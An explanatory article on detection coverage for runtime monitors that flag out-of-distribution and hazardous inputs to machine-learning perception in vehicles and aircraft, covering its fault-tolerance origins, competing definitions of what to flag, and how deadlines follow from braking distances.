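# Metrics for detecting out-of-distribution and hazardous inputs in safety-critical machine learning

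## What does detection coverage measure?

Detection coverage is the probability that a monitor flags a hazard while there is still time to react to it. The monitor watches a machine-learning system in a car, an aircraft or a medical device. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers can say little about how it will handle an input that resembles none of them. They add the monitor to flag such inputs, and coverage is one measure of how well it does this. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, where it has had a closely related meaning since the late 1960s. People who build monitors for machine learning have not settled on a single name for the quantity.

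### The model, the monitor and the safe reaction

Suppose a car steers and brakes using a neural network (the model) that lists the objects in each camera image. The network learned from many labelled pictures of roads with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but none with mattresses. If a mattress falls off a lorry and lands in the lane, the network may leave it off the list or label it as white road marking, and it may do either with high confidence, even though no part of the car has failed.

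An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the inputs the model trained on, relative to a stated reference set. It is hazardous if acting on the model's output could lead to harm. An input can have either property without the other, and detection coverage concerns hazardous inputs.

A monitor observes the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and raises a flag when the output should not be trusted. It is also called a supervisor, checker or runtime monitor. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) describes a supervisor that looks for novelty while the system runs and, on finding it, redirects the software to a "safe track", which contains no machine learning, so engineers can certify it by conventional methods. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses the same arrangement in an automated vehicle. Its anomaly monitor flags a scene that contains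 objects from outside the training data, and a reaction component then switches the vehicle from its AI perception to a deterministic fallback. The vehicle also has a function monitor, which compares several perception models and drops the ones that disagree. Models trained on similar roads could all miss an unfamiliar object such as a mattress and agree that the lane is empty, so the anomaly monitor matters more in that case.

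A flag prevents harm only if the car responds to it by slowing, stopping, changing to its fallback or handing control to the driver. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, treats monitoring, permission for individual commands and recovery as separate steps, and warns that detection alone cannot prevent harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says designers should give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline for it, because detection is ineffective once safe intervention has become infeasible. If a monitor recognises the mattress only as the front wheels roll over it, it has detected the mattress in the ordinary sense, but detection coverage does not count this as a detection.

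### The definition

Coverage counts hazard episodes. An episode is one occurrence of a hazardous condition, with a start time and usually many successive inputs. If the mattress comes into view three seconds before the car would reach it, a camera that takes 30 images a second records 90 images of a single episode. If the monitor misses the first 30 and flags the other 60, it is right on two thirds of the images. Coverage treats all 90 as one episode and uses only the delay between its start and the first flag, which here is one second.

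Whether one second is quick enough depends on the required time, T. This is the longest delay from the start of an episode to the flag that still leaves time for a safe reaction, and it follows from such things as speed, sight distance and brakes. With T at 1.5 seconds the monitor has caught the mattress. With T at 0.8 seconds it has missed it, and the 60 flags that follow change nothing. Detection coverage is then

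C(T) = P(delay ≤ T | episode)

Detection coverage, C(T), is the probability that the monitor raises its first flag no more than T after a hazard episode begins, given that an episode occurs. Because of this condition, it doesn't measure how often hazards occur or how the monitor behaves when there are none. A monitor that flags every image has C(T) = 1 for every T but is worthless, so a coverage figure needs the false alarm rate (flags per hour when no hazard is present) beside it.

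Many monitors score incoming data and raise a flag when the score exceeds a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitors for robot-control networks, defines the detection time as the first moment the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. This convention also suits C(T), because an infinite delay is longer than any T, so a hazard that the monitor never flags counts against it whatever the deadline.

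C(T) is therefore a curve. It can only rise or stay level as T grows, because a flag that has arrived within one second has also arrived within two. Its ceiling, C(∞), is the share of episodes that the monitor flags at all, and for most real monitors one should expect that share to fall short of 1. The curve splits into two factors:

C(T) = C(∞) × P(delay ≤ T | the monitor flags the episode at some point)

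The first factor reflects how many episodes a monitor ever flags, and the second reflects how quickly it flags them. A monitor can be better than another on one factor and worse on the other. For example, one monitor might flag 78 of 100 episodes within a second, 80 within two seconds and no more after that, while another flags 60 within a second, 90 within two and 98 eventually. The first monitor is better for a car that needs the flag within one second, but the second is better if the car can wait two seconds.

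An average delay would hide misses, because it includes only the failures that the monitor detects. *Progress Probes $P^2$* uses the mean detection time over failures caught before the end of the task, and pairs it with the separate aim of reliably telling failures from successes. The second aim is necessary because a monitor that caught only one mattress in ten, each within a tenth of a second, would have an excellent mean. Both misses and late flags lower C(T).

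### Where the idea comes from

Computer engineers of the 1960s built reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding spares. The large calculated gain in reliability depended on the assumption that the machine would notice every failure and switch to the spare without mishap. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider (1969) dropped this assumption in *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems*. They represented the effect of the whole recovery strategy with one parameter, the coverage factor, which is the probability that the system survives a failure without irreparable damage. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, a NASA memorandum on flight computers, dates the idea slightly earlier, to a 1967 report for the US Air Force by the same three engineers and J. P. Roth.

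The example of a primary and a standby server, from the textbook chapter *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, shows how much coverage matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each server has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the other. If the switch to the standby always works, the system goes down only when both servers fail, which happens once in 10,000 missions. If the switch works only 95% of the time, the system also goes down in 5% of the cases where the primary fails, and the total rises to about 6 in 10,000. About five of those six failures come from not noticing the fault and switching, so a third server would prevent only about one of them.

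Bavuso divides fault coverage in this sense into three processes. The system must detect the fault, isolate it to a replaceable unit, and recover, and a failure in any one of these is a coverage failure. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) likewise defines coverage as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs. When a computer detects an error, it may assume the cause was temporary and try to keep using the same component, or it may remove the component. Dugan and Trivedi showed that trying to keep using it can make the whole system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect, because an error that is still present may reappear in a form the detectors cannot catch. The better reaction therefore depends partly on how good the detection is. C(T) measures only detection, the first of Bavuso's three steps,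 so the quality of the reaction must be estimated separately.

The curve with a ceiling was already there in 1979. Bavuso reports a simulation of a very simple computer, modelled gate by gate, in which the experimenters planted single faults at random and counted how many repetitions of a program passed before the output went wrong. With a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, 98 of 211 faults showed up. Across six programs the share ran from 36% to 59%. To describe the delays, the study proposed an exponential curve with a fixed share of faults that never show. With the values fitted to the Fibonacci program, this gives

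C(t) = 0.474 × (1 − e^(−0.491t))

where t counts repetitions. The formula puts coverage at 18% after one repetition, 41% after four and 46% after eight. Running the program for ever would bring it to 47.4% and no further. The result depended mainly on which instructions the program used and how often. That makes sense, since a fault in circuitry that a program never exercises has no way of reaching the output.

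Engineers then turned to fault injection on real hardware, which means deliberately damaging a system many times and recording what it does. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, tested a network of four computers this way. They forced pins on 86 chips of one network controller to zero or one, up to three at a time, in almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. Typically about 93% of the injected faults caused errors. With an early version of the hardware and software, the rest of the network tolerated 85% of them. With the final version, it failed to tolerate 18 faults in 4,019 meaningful experiments, a coverage of 99.55%.

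Arlat and colleagues define coverage in nearly the same way as above. They write C(t) for the probability that a specified event has happened by time t after the fault, and note that its limit is usually below one because no system handles every fault properly. The experimenter chooses the event. If it is "the system has signalled an error", C(t) is a detection coverage, and if it is a condition about correct service, C(t) is a tolerance coverage. The two differed in the experiments because some errors did no visible harm even though nothing had detected them. Arlat and colleagues could not always tell whether another mechanism had dealt with such an error or whether it was still dormant. Detection and tolerance can also be confused when evaluating a monitor. If a car happens to steer around the mattress but its monitor doesn't detect it, that is still a missed detection, even though the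 car came through safely.

For the computers of that period, the evidence on how much the delay matters compared with the ceiling was mixed. In a worked example of two self-checking units, Arlat and colleagues found that the ceiling matters much more than the delay as long as faults are handled very quickly compared with the time between them. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, observed that most earlier studies had measured only the ceiling. They confirmed that delay can have an extremely important effect on dependability, although the exact shape of its distribution matters little when the ceiling is high. In models of this kind, delay is dangerous mainly because a second fault may occur before the system has handled the first, which is rare. On the road, every hazard comes with a deadline, because the car is already approaching the mattress in the first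 image. A monitor that eventually flags 98% of hazards but only 60% in time should therefore be counted as covering 60%.

### Diagnostic coverage

Industrial safety standards have their own version of the idea. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and the automotive standard ISO 26262 derives from it. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry, gives the IEC 61508 definition: the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures that results from automatic diagnostic tests. In practice it is a ratio of failure rates. Write λ_D for the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD for the rate of those that the diagnostics detect. Then

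DC = λ_DD / λ_D

If a component has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and its self-tests catch 900 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90%, and 100 failures per billion hours remain undetected. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the bands for diagnostic coverage in ISO 13849, a standard for machinery: below 60% is none, 60% to 90% is low, 90% to 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) and C(T) both measure the share of dangerous events that a detector catches. DC does not account for delay, so it corresponds more closely to the upper limit of the C(T) curve than to its value at a given T. DC also weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs. Engineers can do this for a relay or a memory chip because they can get the rates from records of past failures.

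### When the fault is an unfamiliar input

Some machine learning papers also draw the parallel with fault tolerance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, describes its monitor as an online fault tolerance mechanism. The coverage formula applies in both fields, but machine learning lacks much of what made it usable in fault tolerance.

An unfamiliar input can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. Automotive engineers use ISO 26262 for malfunctions and a second standard, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), for hazards from a function that works as built but is not good enough. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) places unfamiliar inputs under SOTIF and argues that the SOTIF process should end in a requirement for a supervisor. *VEDLIoT* (2022), a project on deep learning in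 connected devices, points out another reason the older standards fit badly. Standards in the IEC 61508 family assume that software has only systematic faults, meaning design mistakes that a careful process can keep out. A neural network's behaviour depends on the data behind it, and no process guarantees that it will perform as intended.

There is also no complete list of road hazards to sample from, as there was for hardware faults. In the simulated computer, the experimenters could draw faults evenly from a list of every gate, and Arlat and colleagues had 86 chips with a known number of pins. A collection of recorded or staged hazards (a hazard corpus) can contain mattresses, ladders and loose horses, but it is still a sample from an unknown population.

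Coverage depends on how often each hazard occurs, as well as on which hazards are listed. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of debris episodes in time and 60% of fog episodes. If 90% of hazards are debris and the rest are fog, C(T) is 91.5%. If the proportions are reversed, C(T) is 63.5%, with the same monitor and the same T. For hardware, failure records would show which mix is right. For road hazards, evaluators have to estimate or assume the mix, and a coverage figure reported without it is close to meaningless.

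There are also two smaller differences. An experimenter who forces a pin to zero knows exactly when the fault began, but the start of the mattress episode has to be set by convention. It could be the first image in which the mattress fills a few pixels, or the moment the mattress comes within a set distance, and the same flag has a different delay under each choice. A spare also helps much less with the mattress than with a hardware fault. A second computer of the same type usually does not have the first one's broken chip, but a second copy of the network receives the same images and makes the same mistake, so the fallback in these designs tends to be of a different kind.

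### Other things called coverage

The word has at least four further meanings in the same literature, and a figure of "95% coverage" could be any of them.

Coverage can mean the share of inputs on which a model gives an answer instead of abstaining. A network that reads 900 of 1,000 X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist has 90% coverage in this sense. A monitor that flags more inputs lowers coverage.

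In software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code, or of a network's neurons, that a set of tests exercises. Tests that run 950 of a program's 1,000 lines cover 95% of it, whether or not those lines work correctly. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that coverage in safety-critical work traditionally referred to code, and that AI is shifting attention to operating conditions.

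Coverage can also mean the share of a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate, that tests have reached. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), the same group divided the relevant encounters of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 76,416 combinations of altitude, climb rate and time to closest approach. Existing simulations had reached 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. One scenario covers a combination even if the system behaves wrongly in it, so the group calls full coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

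Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and its coverage is the guaranteed probability that the set contains the true answer. With coverage set to 90%, a road-object classifier might return "cyclist or pedestrian" for a blurred figure, and over many images at least 90% of the sets would include the right label. The standard guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones used to calibrate the method, so it does not apply to the mattress.

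## Which inputs should be flagged?

Coverage is the number of episodes that a monitor flags in time divided by the number it should have flagged, so computing it requires deciding which episodes should be flagged. Researchers who build monitors use three different targets: every input from outside the training distribution, every input on which the model makes an error, or every input on which acting on the model's output could lead to harm.

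### Three targets

The undetected mattress meets all three descriptions, but many inputs meet only one.

Valentin's (2022) master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. If an eagle appears in the top left corner, the image is out-of-distribution (OOD), because none of the training images had an eagle in them. But the runway is as visible as ever, so the network should still locate the aircraft correctly.

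Suppose a car passes a no-parking sign of a kind common in its training data, and the network misclassifies it as a no-stopping sign. The error has no consequences because the car was not going to park or stop.

When a network misses a pedestrian in plain view, the miss is both an error and a hazard. If the pedestrian is hidden behind a parked van, the network may detect every visible object correctly and the car may still be going too fast to stop when she steps out. This is a hazard without a network error, and it occurs on a street like thousands in the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) similarly separates novelty from hazard. Its table of driving scenarios has one entry for novel scenes with no added risk of collision and another for risky scenes that the training data contain.

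The error target has a precise definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a model f gets right its scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Anything else is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect monitor flags all of it and nothing more. The scope belongs to one particular network. If developers retrain the network, it will make different errors, and the monitor's target moves with them. The OOD target depends only on the task and the training data, so it stays where it is when a different network learns from the same data.

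Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection because they believed that a network is correct on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others. But a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case flagging it makes the system less available for no benefit. It may also get a familiar input wrong, and a monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs will miss that error.

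### How many errors does an OOD detector catch?

Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens. For familiar data they used three standard collections of small images: CIFAR10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle), CIFAR100 (a hundred kinds of object) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained classes the network had never learned, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained test images with adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool the network. They used two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios.

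In their first experiment, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and measured the share of the network's errors it caught. They could do this because they knew which set each image came from. The detector should do best on new classes, because the network cannot classify those images correctly. Even there, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. The share was lower for altered images and for attacks, and in those scenarios the detector also flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

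Even the 93% is probably too high for most driving, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the experimenters included. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, a mix closer to that of most driving, it catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

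In the second experiment, Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD results identify the best monitor for errors. They compared six monitors, two of which examine the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training classes, and Outside-the-Box flags features that fall outside the ranges seen in training. The other four monitors use the network's outputs, either its confidence in its top answer or an "energy" score computed from all the raw outputs, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually strong internal signals. The team compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once on finding OOD images and once on finding errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in this way on OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest when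 the target was errors.

Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including the few images that the network still gets wrong after training. When the team left those images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision.

These results date from 2022 and come from small images. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, the team used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels that a monitor in service doesn't have. The tests used single images with no deadline, so the results are evidence about the ceiling of the C(T) curve, not its value at any particular T.

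Later and parallel work supports the main finding and narrows it. At about the same time, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran a separate comparison on a wider range of data, including wildlife photographs and tissue images. No published method they tested beat the network's own confidence in its top answer across a realistic range of failures. They measured the error rate among the answers that a monitor lets through, averaged over all thresholds. When CIFAR100 images showed unfamiliar members of familiar categories, this rate was 7.0% with plain confidence and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. When the images showed new classes from another collection, the Mahalanobis distance did better, with 22.2% against 25.5% for plain confidence. OOD methods were useful mainly when the input was very unlike the training data.

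Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern four years later in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They gave a monitor two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for confidence, and had it accept an answer only if both passed their thresholds. When very different images were mixed into CIFAR100, adding the second score cut the average error rate among accepted answers from 36.8% to 31.3% at best. With similar-looking images, the rate fell from 20.2% to 19.6% at best. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because their measure picks the best pair of thresholds at each level of acceptance, so an extra score cannot make the result worse. They also trained the same network in two ways and found that one version was better at spotting handwritten digits as foreign, while the other was better at ranking its own errors, so a developer's choice between them would depend on whether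 the monitor is meant to catch foreign inputs or errors.

Many OOD detectors also have trouble identifying OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the popular methods measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the network's label prediction is uncertain, neither of which is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network mapped both to nearly the same region of feature space. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

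Even so, researchers still treat OOD inputs as the ones to flag. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for instance, frames the task as deciding whether an input belongs to the model's training distribution.

### Out of which distribution?

In a benchmark, an image is OOD if it comes from a different dataset than the in-distribution images. Images from a car's camera have no such label, and the boundary is hard to draw. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR10 test images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they became OOD. Calling a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy falls below a fixed limit would be unambiguous, but a monitor has to decide about one image at a time.

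Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) also depends on what it is compared with. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may hold too few examples for the network to learn it. A third sign may be in the data, but the network fails to learn it because of how the developers set up the training. The review counts all three as OOD, the Chinese sign relative to the design domain and the other two relative to the model.

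If the reference is the training data, the set of inputs that should be flagged changes whenever the data do. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input with a probability close to zero under the training data, and they accept that fog stops being one once foggy images are added to the data, even though the roads are as foggy as before. A coverage figure that uses this set as its denominator can therefore rise or fall after retraining even if the monitor flags the same episodes.

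Valentin calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications, for much the same reason. One could try to describe the reference in words, as all feasible pictures of a runway on approach, in clear weather, between 300 and 3,000 feet, with the sun at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn. But there is always another condition to add, and even a perfect description would guarantee little about how the model performs, because no finite training set fills it. He therefore defines the term by whether one can rely on the model. His definition starts from a family of models, the ones that developers would get by training the same system again with different random seeds, resampled data or slightly different designs. An input is in-distribution if

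- a true answer exists for it,
- the models' estimates of their own uncertainty are very likely to be well calibrated, meaning that errors are about as large and as frequent as the estimates imply, and
- the models' predictions are close to one another.

Every other input is OOD. The image of the runway with the eagle should pass all three tests, but a picture of a cat fails the first because it has no runway approach angle.

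This definition solves the eagle problem by coming close to the error target. A familiar sign on which retrained copies of the network disagree would now count as OOD. The definition is also hard to apply to a single input, since calibration is a property of many predictions. And models can agree and still be wrong. In Valentin's example, simple linear models that all fit the same data converge to nearly the same line, so they still agree far from any data point, where the line may be badly off.

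### The case for the OOD target

The main practical argument for flagging OOD inputs rather than model errors is that testers only need to know where each input came from, not its correct answer. Guérin and colleagues reply that public datasets already have labels, so counting errors on them is easy. This reply is weaker for thousands of hours of new, unannotated recordings from a fleet of cars. A similar argument applies to building the monitor, because developers cannot collect examples of everything unfamiliar in advance but can draw a boundary around the data they have. Valentin requires developers to construct the detector without any examples labelled as OOD.

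An OOD monitor can also warn before anything has gone wrong. If fog thickens along a road, the network may keep detecting every vehicle for another minute. An evaluator who counts only errors would score a flag during that minute as a false alarm, even though it may be the most useful flag of the journey. Hodge and colleagues describe a system for ships that looks further ahead by using a simulation to predict the vessel's next state and a detector to check whether that state would be unfamiliar.

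Another reason to flag OOD inputs is that the safety case doesn't cover them. A safety case is the developers' documented argument that a system is safe enough in its intended conditions. If the car leaves those conditions, the developers have no grounds for expecting the network to give the right answer, even if it does. Hodge and colleagues say that a system may well operate safely on an OOD input, but that the safety case cannot guarantee it.

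The York review finds uses for OOD detection at every stage of development. Engineers can write a measurable requirement for the detector into the specification, look for gaps in the training data, find regions where the trained model is weak, and watch for unfamiliar inputs once the system is in service. In service, OOD detection is only one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the model's outputs and the assumptions of the safety case. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that equate "in-distribution" with "safe". An input can lie inside the design domain and still be dangerous, because the specification was incomplete or the model did not learn what it should have. They also observe that most studies examine the effect on the model but not the resulting effect on the vehicle.

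Some researchers favour detectors that take account of the task. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a general-purpose detector may raise a flag because the picture has changed. Taking account of the task brings the target closer to harm, which a safety figure should measure. Harm is also the most laborious target to apply, because for each driving episode someone has to judge what the car would have done with the network's output and whether anyone could have been hurt, and that depends on speed, traffic and the rest of the system.

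### One monitor, three figures

The choice of target can change the result more than a better monitor would. In an invented example, a monitor that is good at noticing unfamiliar objects runs on 200 video clips, each containing one episode. For each target, the table shows how many clips count and how many of those the monitor flags within the required time. The error figure is the lowest, largely because of the 70 misread parking signs. Training the monitor to catch those would raise the figure without making anyone safer.

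| What the clip shows | Outside the training distribution | Model error | Could lead to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle above the road, no effect | 63 of 70 | – | – |
| Mattress in the lane, not detected | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Ordinary parking sign, misread | – | 21 of 70 | – |
| Pedestrian in plain view, missed | – | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pedestrian hidden behind a van | – | – | 0 of 10 |
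| All clips that count | 90 of 100 | 54 of 120 | 33 of 60 |
| **Coverage** | **90%** | **45%** | **55%** |

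## How much time does the system have?

A flag counts towards coverage only if it arrives within the required time, T, so evaluators must work out T first. Automotive engineers do a similar calculation for faults in electrical or electronic systems. The ISO 26262 standard defines the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the shortest time from such a fault to a possible hazardous event. The practitioner blog entry *FTTI* (fusabitesize, 2024) adds the condition that no safety mechanism intervenes. It gives the example of a 500-millisecond FTTI for the requirement that a car must not accelerate unintentionally.

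The whole response has to fit into this interval. The system must detect the fault, decide what to do and carry out the reaction, and T is what remains for detection:

T = FTTI − decision time − reaction time

If deciding takes 50 of the 500 milliseconds and cutting the engine's power takes 250, the detector has the remaining 200. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, observe that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how to do it.

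An unfamiliar input involves no component failure, so the available time is measured from the start of the hazard episode to the hazardous event. The moment of the hazardous event can also be hard to define. If a fault makes a car drift out of its lane, the event might begin when a wheel touches the line, when another car is close enough to hit, or at the collision. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement for the start of the hazardous event.

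One proposed way to determine the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) uses the Streetscope Collision Hazard Measure, a score from 0 to 100. Its inputs include the distance to other objects, relative speed, acceleration, traffic, visibility and the state of the road. Engineers choose a threshold on this score for each combination of malfunction, driving situation and type of harm. They then inject the fault in repeated runs and time how long the score takes to cross the threshold. The shortest time becomes the FTTI. With a threshold of 60, for example, five runs might take 2.3, 1.9, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, which gives an FTTI of 1.6 seconds. The result still depends on the chosen threshold and the number of runs, since a sixth run might take only 1.4 seconds. But two teams that use the same threshold on the same recordings will get the same answer, whereas two engineers who watch a video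 might disagree about when the situation became dangerous.

### Working out T from the braking distance

For an obstacle in the lane, the available time T can be calculated mostly from speeds and distances. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) applies this approach to commercial trucks. It also works for a car, illustrated here with invented numbers.

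Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when an object comes into view 100 metres ahead. If nothing intervenes, the car hits it after 4 seconds. The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second, so it needs 25² / (2 × 6), or about 52 metres, to stop. It must therefore start braking within the first 48 metres, which take 1.9 seconds. If the decision and the brake actuators use up 0.5 seconds, about 1.4 seconds remain for detection. A camera that takes ten images a second records 14 images in that time. In general,

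T = d/v − v/(2a) − r

where d is the distance at which the object comes into view, v is the speed, a is the deceleration and r is the delay between the flag and the start of braking.

At 30 m/s the car needs 75 metres to stop, and T falls to 0.33 seconds, or three images. Increasing the speed from 25 to 30 m/s cuts T by three quarters, because the car covers the distance sooner and needs more of it for braking. At about 32 m/s no time is left. A wet road also shortens T. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², T at 25 m/s is 0.38 seconds instead of 1.4.

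T also depends on what the system does with the flag. If the car at 25 m/s hands control to a driver who needs two seconds to start braking, T is slightly below zero, so even an instant flag would come too late. The same monitor, with the same delays, can therefore have high coverage in one vehicle and none in another.

C(T) counts every flag after the deadline as a miss, even though the harm increases gradually with the delay. If the flag comes a tenth of a second late, the car still brakes for most of the distance and hits the object at about 5.5 m/s instead of 25. Robotics researchers use a similar cut-off, the point after which a failure can no longer be averted. To measure how bad the misses are, evaluators need a second figure, such as the average speed at impact.

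### From images to episodes

Developers often know a monitor's hit rate on single images, but they can calculate coverage from that rate alone only if hits on different images are independent. Suppose they are, and that the monitor scores each image separately, hits on half of all images that show a hazard, and raises a flag at the third hit so that one odd image doesn't stop the car. The chance of at least three hits is then 99.4% with 14 images of the hazard and 12.5% with three.

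Now suppose that the monitor recognises some objects in every image and the others in none. If half of the objects are in each group, coverage is 50% regardless of the number of images.

Most real monitors probably lie between these extremes. For example, half of the objects might be easy, with hits on 90% of their images, and the other half hard, with hits on 10%. In all three cases, a test on single images would give the same hit rate, 50%.

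| How the monitor behaves | Coverage with 14 images | Coverage with 3 images |
|---|---|---|
| Each image hits independently, with probability 50% | 99.4% | 12.5% |
| Half of the objects at 90% per image, half at 10% | 57.9% | 36.5% |
| All images of an object hit, or none | 50% | 50% |

Dependence between images lowers coverage when there are many of them, because the extra images are no longer new chances of a hit. It raises coverage when there are only three images and all three must be hits.

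Neighbouring images depend on one another because they show nearly the same thing. At 25 m/s the camera moves 2.5 metres between images, while the mattress, the light and the background stay the same. A typical trained network has no memory of earlier images. It always gives the same output for the same image and usually gives similar outputs for similar images. The object's apparent size changes most. Over 14 images the car goes from 100 metres away to about 65, and the object comes to look half as large again, so the later images probably have a better chance of a hit. Over three images at 30 m/s it grows by only about a tenth, so the three images are nearly identical.

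Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a single wrong output rarely leads to a dangerous event, because engineers design such systems so that no single failure can cause one. A model that keeps giving wrong outputs for some time is more dangerous. For example, a monitor that misses 14 images across 100 hazardous episodes of 14 images each detects 99% of the images. It still catches every hazard if the misses are spread across episodes, but it misses one of the 100 hazards if they all fall in the same episode.

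### The runway-sign detector

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses a safety target for an aircraft to derive how often a neural network must be right on a single image. In the example, the network is part of an emergency braking system with a forward-facing camera. It detects No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. Although this network detects a known sign, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs requires the same calculation of the probability that a detection is confirmed before a deadline.

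The target depends on the consequences of a failure. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which diagrams how component failures combine into a system failure, divides this allowance among the components. The share for signs the network misses is 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this share, chiefly because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. The detector may therefore miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, so it must confirm the sign with a probability of at least 0.9998.

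The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s (30 knots) and can brake at 6 m/s². The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the system must be able to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. With these values, the formula for the car gives a T of about 1.2 seconds. Pai adopts the finding from earlier work on the same system that the detector has 12 images to decide on, which would fit into that time at roughly ten a second. The aircraft travels 46 of the 85 metres while the pilot reacts. If the system braked by itself without delay, T would be 4.2 seconds.

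The detector confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images hit, in any order. If each image hits independently with probability p, then

P(confirmed) = Σ (12 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 12

The formula gives 0.9998 when p is about 0.876. Pai sets the requirement at 0.9 to leave a margin. At that rate, the formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000, even though the network misses one image in ten.

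The threshold of six hits is also a choice. If five were enough, the network would be allowed to miss about 18% of images, and if seven were required, only about 9%. Requiring fewer hits makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there, but Pai considers only the case where a sign is present, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

The derivation assumes that the camera works, that no data get lost or corrupted on the way, that nothing else in view resembles the sign, and that every image has the same chance of a hit. It also assumes that the images are independent, though Pai concedes that they are not, because they are successive views of one scene. Pai argues that this is acceptable because the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Testers must then check that the detector meets those requirements on real sequences of images,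 without assuming independence.

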